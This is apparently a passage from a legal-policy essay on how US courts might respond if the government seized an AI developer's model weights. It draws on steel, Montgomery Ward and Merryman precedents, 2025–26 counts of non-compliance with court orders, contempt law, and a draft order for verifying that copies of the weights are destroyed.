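The Hoover Institution's *Emergency Powers during a Viral Pandemic* cites the defeat of the eviction ban and a vaccine mandate as evidence that presidents have much less emergency power over domestic affairs than over national security. A takeover would involve both. Officials would point to a foreign threat, while the company would describe the seizure of an American business. The Court treated the steel seizure as domestic despite the Korean War, and it rejected the president's tariffs in 2026 while his declared emergencies were still in force.

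### What researchers have measured

*The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) examined every civil rights and liberties case the Court had decided over about six decades, and compared wartime cases with similar ones from peacetime. This is better evidence of how courts usually behave than a few famous cases. In wartime, the justices were substantially more likely to rule against the person claiming a right, but, surprisingly, only in cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal cases.

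*The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, a shorter account of the work, offers an explanation. It suggests that in a case about the war, the justices stop balancing rights against security and instead check that the democratic branches are restraining each other. If this is right, a judge reviewing a takeover would care most about whether Congress had approved it. That would help a developer challenge an order with no statute behind it, but would badly hurt a challenge to an act of Congress. However, the explanation is a conjecture, and most disputes over business property fall outside the cases studied. The absence of a wartime effect also does not show that the justices were independent in security cases, since they may defer in those cases in peacetime too.

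A crisis may also affect the Supreme Court only briefly. Levey (2013) studied the Court's terms from 1994 to 2004 and found that it became more conservative in civil liberties and criminal cases after the September 11 attacks, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms.

Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020), in *The Bound Executive*, tested the common belief that only the executive matters in an emergency by surveying more than 100 countries during the first months of the pandemic. They found that courts, legislatures and local governments all played important roles in checking national leaders. In Israel, for example, the Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that the security service could not keep tracking the phones of infected people unless parliament passed a law allowing it. But Ginsburg and Versteeg think the common belief does describe national security crises, which differ from pandemics. Officials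 can't easily keep a virus secret, and outside experts can check much of what they say about it. A takeover based on classified reports would look more like a national security crisis than a pandemic.

### The argument that courts should yield

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend the older view. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that every government trades some liberty for security, and that an emergency changes how much it should trade. They think the executive has better information than judges and can act faster. It will make mistakes, but they see no reason to expect judges to make fewer, so they argue that courts should defer until the danger passes. They add that courts have done this. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that elections and public opinion restrain a modern president far more than law does, partly because a president who loses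 the public's trust can get little done.

This argument is strongest during an attack. If hackers were using a stolen copy of a model to shut down hospitals, a judge who halted the government's response for two days while trying to understand the problem could do great harm.

It is weaker on other points. Courts have reason to defer to officials' superior information only if officials share it honestly, which they did not do in *Korematsu*. That information also matters much less when the question is what a statute means. Public opinion may do little to protect a single unpopular company, particularly if the reasons for the seizure are secret. David Cole, another law professor, has argued that even late rulings are useful because they set limits for the next emergency. *Youngstown* is an example, since any government lawyer planning a seizure today has to find a way around it.

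Posner and Vermeule's account is about half right as a description of what courts do. Courts have often been slow, and they have usually accepted the government's view of the danger. But they have been more willing, even in wartime, to rule that Congress never gave officials the power they used.

### Obedience, delay and defiance

Truman disagreed with the *Youngstown* ruling, but within hours he ordered Sawyer to return the mills. The steelworkers went on strike at once and stayed out until late July, so by obeying the Court, Truman lost the steel production he had seized the mills to protect. The companies could easily confirm that he had obeyed because their own managers were running the mills.

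The retailer Montgomery Ward won its first ruling against a wartime seizure but did not get its property back until after the war. In April 1944, President Roosevelt seized its Chicago operations because the company had refused to follow a wartime labour order, and two soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. The government returned the property in May. In December, after another labour dispute, Roosevelt sent the army into Ward's stores and warehouses in seven cities. A district judge ruled in January 1945 that this seizure was unlawful, partly because the wartime seizure statute did not cover a retailer, but he let the army stay during the appeal. The appeals court reversed his ruling in June. The army left in October, and in November the Supreme Court disposed of the case as moot.

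Officials held the stores for almost ten months without disobeying any court order. An AI developer should probably worry more about a long seizure like this than about officials openly defying a court. If the government used a model for ten months and then returned the data centres, the company would have to argue that its case was not moot because officials might have kept a copy of the model.

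The executive branch has also openly defied a court order. In May 1861, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer suspected of burning railway bridges, and held him at Fort McHenry in Baltimore. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general in charge to bring Merryman to court. The general refused, saying that President Lincoln had authorised him to suspend prisoners' right to have a judge review their detention. Taney sent a US marshal to arrest the general for contempt, but the marshal could not get into the fort. Taney acknowledged that the army could overpower anyone the marshal gathered to help, so he wrote an opinion and sent it to Lincoln.

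Lincoln did not free Merryman in response. He told Congress in July that enforcing one law too strictly during a rebellion might have let all the others fail. The army later handed Merryman to the civilian authorities, who never tried him. Congress authorised the suspension two years later. *Ex parte Merryman* is an extreme case, but an administration that believed a model was about to cause a catastrophe might find Lincoln's reasoning attractive.

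### How often officials have disobeyed since 2025

Several organisations have counted cases in which the second Trump administration disobeyed, or allegedly disobeyed, a court. An early count by the Washington Post, described in Irish Legal News' *Trump administration accused of flouting court rulings in over 50 cases*, included plaintiffs' accusations. Thanawala's (2026) count for the Associated Press, in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, included only lawsuits in which a district judge had ruled that the administration was violating an order.

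Pompilio and Wittes (2026) counted habeas cases involving immigrants in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, written for the legal publication Lawfare. In a habeas case, a prisoner asks a judge to decide whether the detention is lawful. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), which its editors have updated several times, counts immigrants' habeas cases separately from other lawsuits.

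| Count | Period | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, in Irish Legal News | January to mid-July 2025 | Lawsuits in which plaintiffs accused officials of defying or frustrating a ruling | 57 of 165 adverse rulings (35%) |
| Thanawala | First 15 months of the term | Lawsuits, mostly over policies, in which a judge found a violation | At least 31, about one in eight of those in which a court had blocked the government |
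| Just Security | January 2025 to March 2026 | Cases outside the habeas wave in which judges raised concerns about compliance | 34 |
| Pompilio and Wittes | January 2025 to early April 2026 | Immigration habeas cases in which officials did not fully follow a specific order | 300 |
| Just Security | January 2025 to June 2026 | Immigration habeas cases with non-compliance | At least 740 |

By April 11, Lawfare's total had already risen to 355, Wang (2026) reports in *The Week That Was*. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to help search court dockets, then a person checked each case. They left out cases in which officials had merely annoyed a judge, for example by repeating arguments that other judges had rejected. But some of their choices raise the total. For example, they normally counted a detainee's transfer as a violation if the docket did not show whether it happened before or after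 a judge forbade it (Pompilio, *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*).

The violations varied greatly in seriousness. In 143 of the 300 cases, officials missed a deadline to file a document, sometimes by only an hour. In 110 they did not release someone by the deadline, and in eight they deported people whom a judge had ordered them not to remove. Almost two thirds of the cases came from Minnesota, where a large immigration operation had overwhelmed the government's lawyers. Disorganisation probably explains many of the violations. A takeover would be a single prominent case with senior lawyers, so missed paperwork would be less likely, and the deliberate violations are a more relevant warning of what could happen.

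Officials usually complied eventually. Pompilio and Wittes found that they did so in almost all of the habeas cases after further orders or threats of contempt. In the lawsuits that Thanawala reviewed, officials backed down in about a third. But eventual compliance would help a developer much less than it helps most plaintiffs. In one Minnesota case, a judge barred officials at 10:06 a.m. from moving a detainee out of the state, and they moved him at 2:10 p.m. They could later bring him back, but in the same four hours, officials with a fast connection could copy a set of model weights several times.

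#### The government's answer

The White House told Thanawala that the administration would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings" and said that higher courts had overturned unlawful ones. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said officials were generally "complying, appealing and winning". The record partly supports this. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the policy, limited what the district judge could do about the violation, or both. Government lawyers have also usually argued that officials were following an order as they understood it, rather than claiming a right to ignore it.

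But a later victory does not excuse earlier disobedience, because a party must normally obey an order until a court suspends or reverses it. Judge Patrick Schiltz, a Republican appointee in Minnesota, made this point in January 2026 when he wrote that the immigration agency ICE had probably violated more orders that month than some agencies had "in their entire existence", as Just Security quotes him. The word "lawful" in the White House statement is a worrying qualification if officials decide for themselves which rulings are lawful.

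### The contempt inquiry over the deportation flights

The best-known dispute concerns the Venezuelans whom officials flew to El Salvador in March 2025. Judge James Boasberg barred their removal under an 18th-century wartime law and told government lawyers in court that any planes in the air had to turn around. Two planeloads of migrants still went to a Salvadoran prison, where they spent about four months. In April 2025, Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt.

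No court has yet punished anyone. A D.C. Circuit panel set aside Boasberg's finding in August 2025. In November the full court voted 8–3 not to revive it, although several judges wrote that he could resume his inquiry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025). He did, and in April 2026 a second panel ordered him to stop. Judge Rao wrote that criminal contempt requires an order that is "clear and specific", and that Boasberg's order had not clearly forbidden officials to transfer the migrants to Salvadoran custody, as quoted in JURIST's *US appellate court ends contempt inquiry over migrant deportations* (2026).

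Lederman (2026), in *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, argued that senior Justice Department officials had plotted to prevent judicial review and that the panel had effectively condoned it. In June, the D.C. Circuit vacated the panel's order and agreed to hear the case as a full court, but left an earlier pause on the inquiry in place. In August, 204 former judges argued in Democracy Defenders Fund's *Brief of 204 Former Judges as Amici Curiae in Support of Respondents* (2026) that a court cannot function without the power to punish contempt.

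At the hearing on September 29, a government lawyer said that officials had complied and that investigating crimes was a prosecutor's job, not a judge's. Many of the judges seemed sceptical, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). The court had apparently not ruled by early December, more than 20 months after the flights.

Whatever the full court decides, the April ruling gives developers reason to seek a specific written order. If an order said only to "return the model," officials could keep a copy and argue that they had complied. The company's lawyers should give the judge a draft order that names each forbidden act, and should ask that anything the judge says aloud also appear in the written order.

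### Fines, jail and the marshals

A judge can hold a disobedient official in civil or criminal contempt. Civil contempt is meant to force compliance, usually through a daily fine or detention that ends when the official obeys. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, but the president can pardon it, as The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet* points out. The judge must normally ask the Justice Department to prosecute the contempt, and can appoint another lawyer only if the department declines.

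*The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo, 2018) is the first broad study of how courts use the contempt power against federal agencies. Parrillo searched thousands of cases and found more than 80 opinions in which a court had held an agency or its officials in contempt. Judges had tried to fine an agency in only 12 cases, and appeals courts consistently blocked the fines, according to The Regulatory Review's *Achieving Agency Compliance* (2017). One reason is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government for money without its consent. Lawyers disagree about whether a contempt fine breaks that rule.

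Higher courts have avoided ruling out sanctions entirely. According to Notice & Comment, Parrillo thinks that a contempt finding still deters officials because it shames them. That conclusion may be less reliable now. Former judges told Thanawala's reviewers that earlier administrations had usually apologised when a judge confronted them, whereas the current one has sometimes been combative. In 2026, a Minnesota judge fined a government lawyer because officials had not returned a detainee's identity documents, and the local US attorney called the fine "a lawless abuse of judicial power".

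One of the older cases was a dispute over who owned a shipping line. The Dollar family had transferred its controlling shares to a federal agency in 1938. The family later said the shares were only security for a debt, and sued to get them back. It won in the D.C. Circuit, but officials would not give up the shares. In 1951 that court held several officials in contempt, including Charles Sawyer, who seized the steel mills the following year.

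The Supreme Court put the sanctions on hold. Justice Jackson warned that the Court should not seem indifferent to official disobedience and that delay would make the bad example worse, as the Cato Institute recounts. The two sides then settled and split the money from selling the shares. A developer in the same position might also have to settle, even with a final ruling in its favour.

Judges have no force of their own to use against officials who refuse to obey. A statute requires US marshals to carry out court orders, but the marshals work for the Justice Department. A judge can appoint someone else to deliver an order or, in some cases, to do what a party has refused to do. But that person could not get past armed guards at a military data centre, just as Taney's marshal could not enter Fort McHenry.

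The company may have more leverage over private firms than over the government. A cloud provider or rival developer that holds a copy for the government has no sovereign immunity, and a large daily fine could hurt it. The company should therefore ask the judge to name those firms in the order and have it served on them directly.

### Checking that officials have given up the weights

Unlike the steel companies, an AI developer might never know whether officials had fully obeyed a court order. Parrillo (2019) found that even in ordinary cases against agencies, the central problem is that the judge lacks information about why an agency has fallen short and whether it could do more. Some violations in the New Jersey habeas cases did not appear on the docket and came to light only because a judge had ordered the government to list its own failures. The government reported more than 50, and another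 judge later called the list incomplete.

No court has ordered the return of seized model weights. If a developer won the Friday-evening case, a checkable order might read:

> 1. Within 24 hours, the Secretary shall give the court a list of every complete or partial copy of the weights, and every model made from them, that any agency or contractor has held since the seizure. The list shall state where each copy is and who has had access to it.
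> 2. Within 24 hours, the Secretary shall give the court's inspector the access and network logs of every system that has held a copy, and the serial number of every drive.
> 3. Within three days, the Secretary shall return the company's equipment and original files, give the inspector one encrypted copy, and destroy all others.
> 4. For each copy destroyed, an official who saw it happen shall certify under penalty of perjury when, where and how.
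> 5. No defendant or contractor may run the weights or any model made from them.
> 6. For one year, the inspector may examine any listed system without notice.

The inspector can use the access logs in paragraph 2 to check the list in paragraph 1. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the logs show 6 terabytes leaving the server that held them, officials may have made three copies, and they would need to explain a list with only one. Someone who removes a drive and copies it elsewhere may leave no trace on the network, so the inspector also needs the serial numbers. Officials could also edit logs they control. A judge can reduce that risk by ordering them to have each entry sent to the inspector as it is created, but this protects only entries made after the order, which is another reason to request it on the first night.

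A deletion certificate is a promise, but it has some value because it makes a named person responsible. Pompilio and Wittes note that in most habeas cases nobody identified the people who had violated the orders. Courts traditionally presume that officials have done their duty, so the government would probably argue that the certificate is enough. Some judges have become less willing to presume that officials have complied, including Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui, who wrote in 2025 that "trust, but verify is in".

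The certificate should also describe how officials destroyed the copy, because deleting a file often leaves the data on the drive until something overwrites it. Officials could physically destroy the drive. If they had always kept the copy encrypted, they could destroy the key instead, but that works only if nobody has another copy of the key.

The inspector would need technical skill and probably a security clearance, so the company could propose several people who already have one. An inspector can search for exact copies by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from each file. But changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so a retrained or compressed version would not match. To find those versions, the inspector would have to compare the weights directly or test whether a suspicious model behaves like the company's. A model that officials had trained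 on the seized model's answers would be even harder to identify, because it might share none of the original weights.

Paragraph 3 leaves one encrypted copy in neutral custody because the government will probably appeal, and a judge may hesitate to order every copy destroyed if a higher court might later rule that officials were entitled to one.

An inspector can confirm that the listed copies are gone, but cannot search every classified system or every place a drive could be stored. The ban on use in paragraph 5 may therefore protect the company better than the deletion clauses, because large-scale use is harder to hide than a drive. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power and involves many people, any of whom might report it. A hidden copy also becomes less useful as newer models surpass it.
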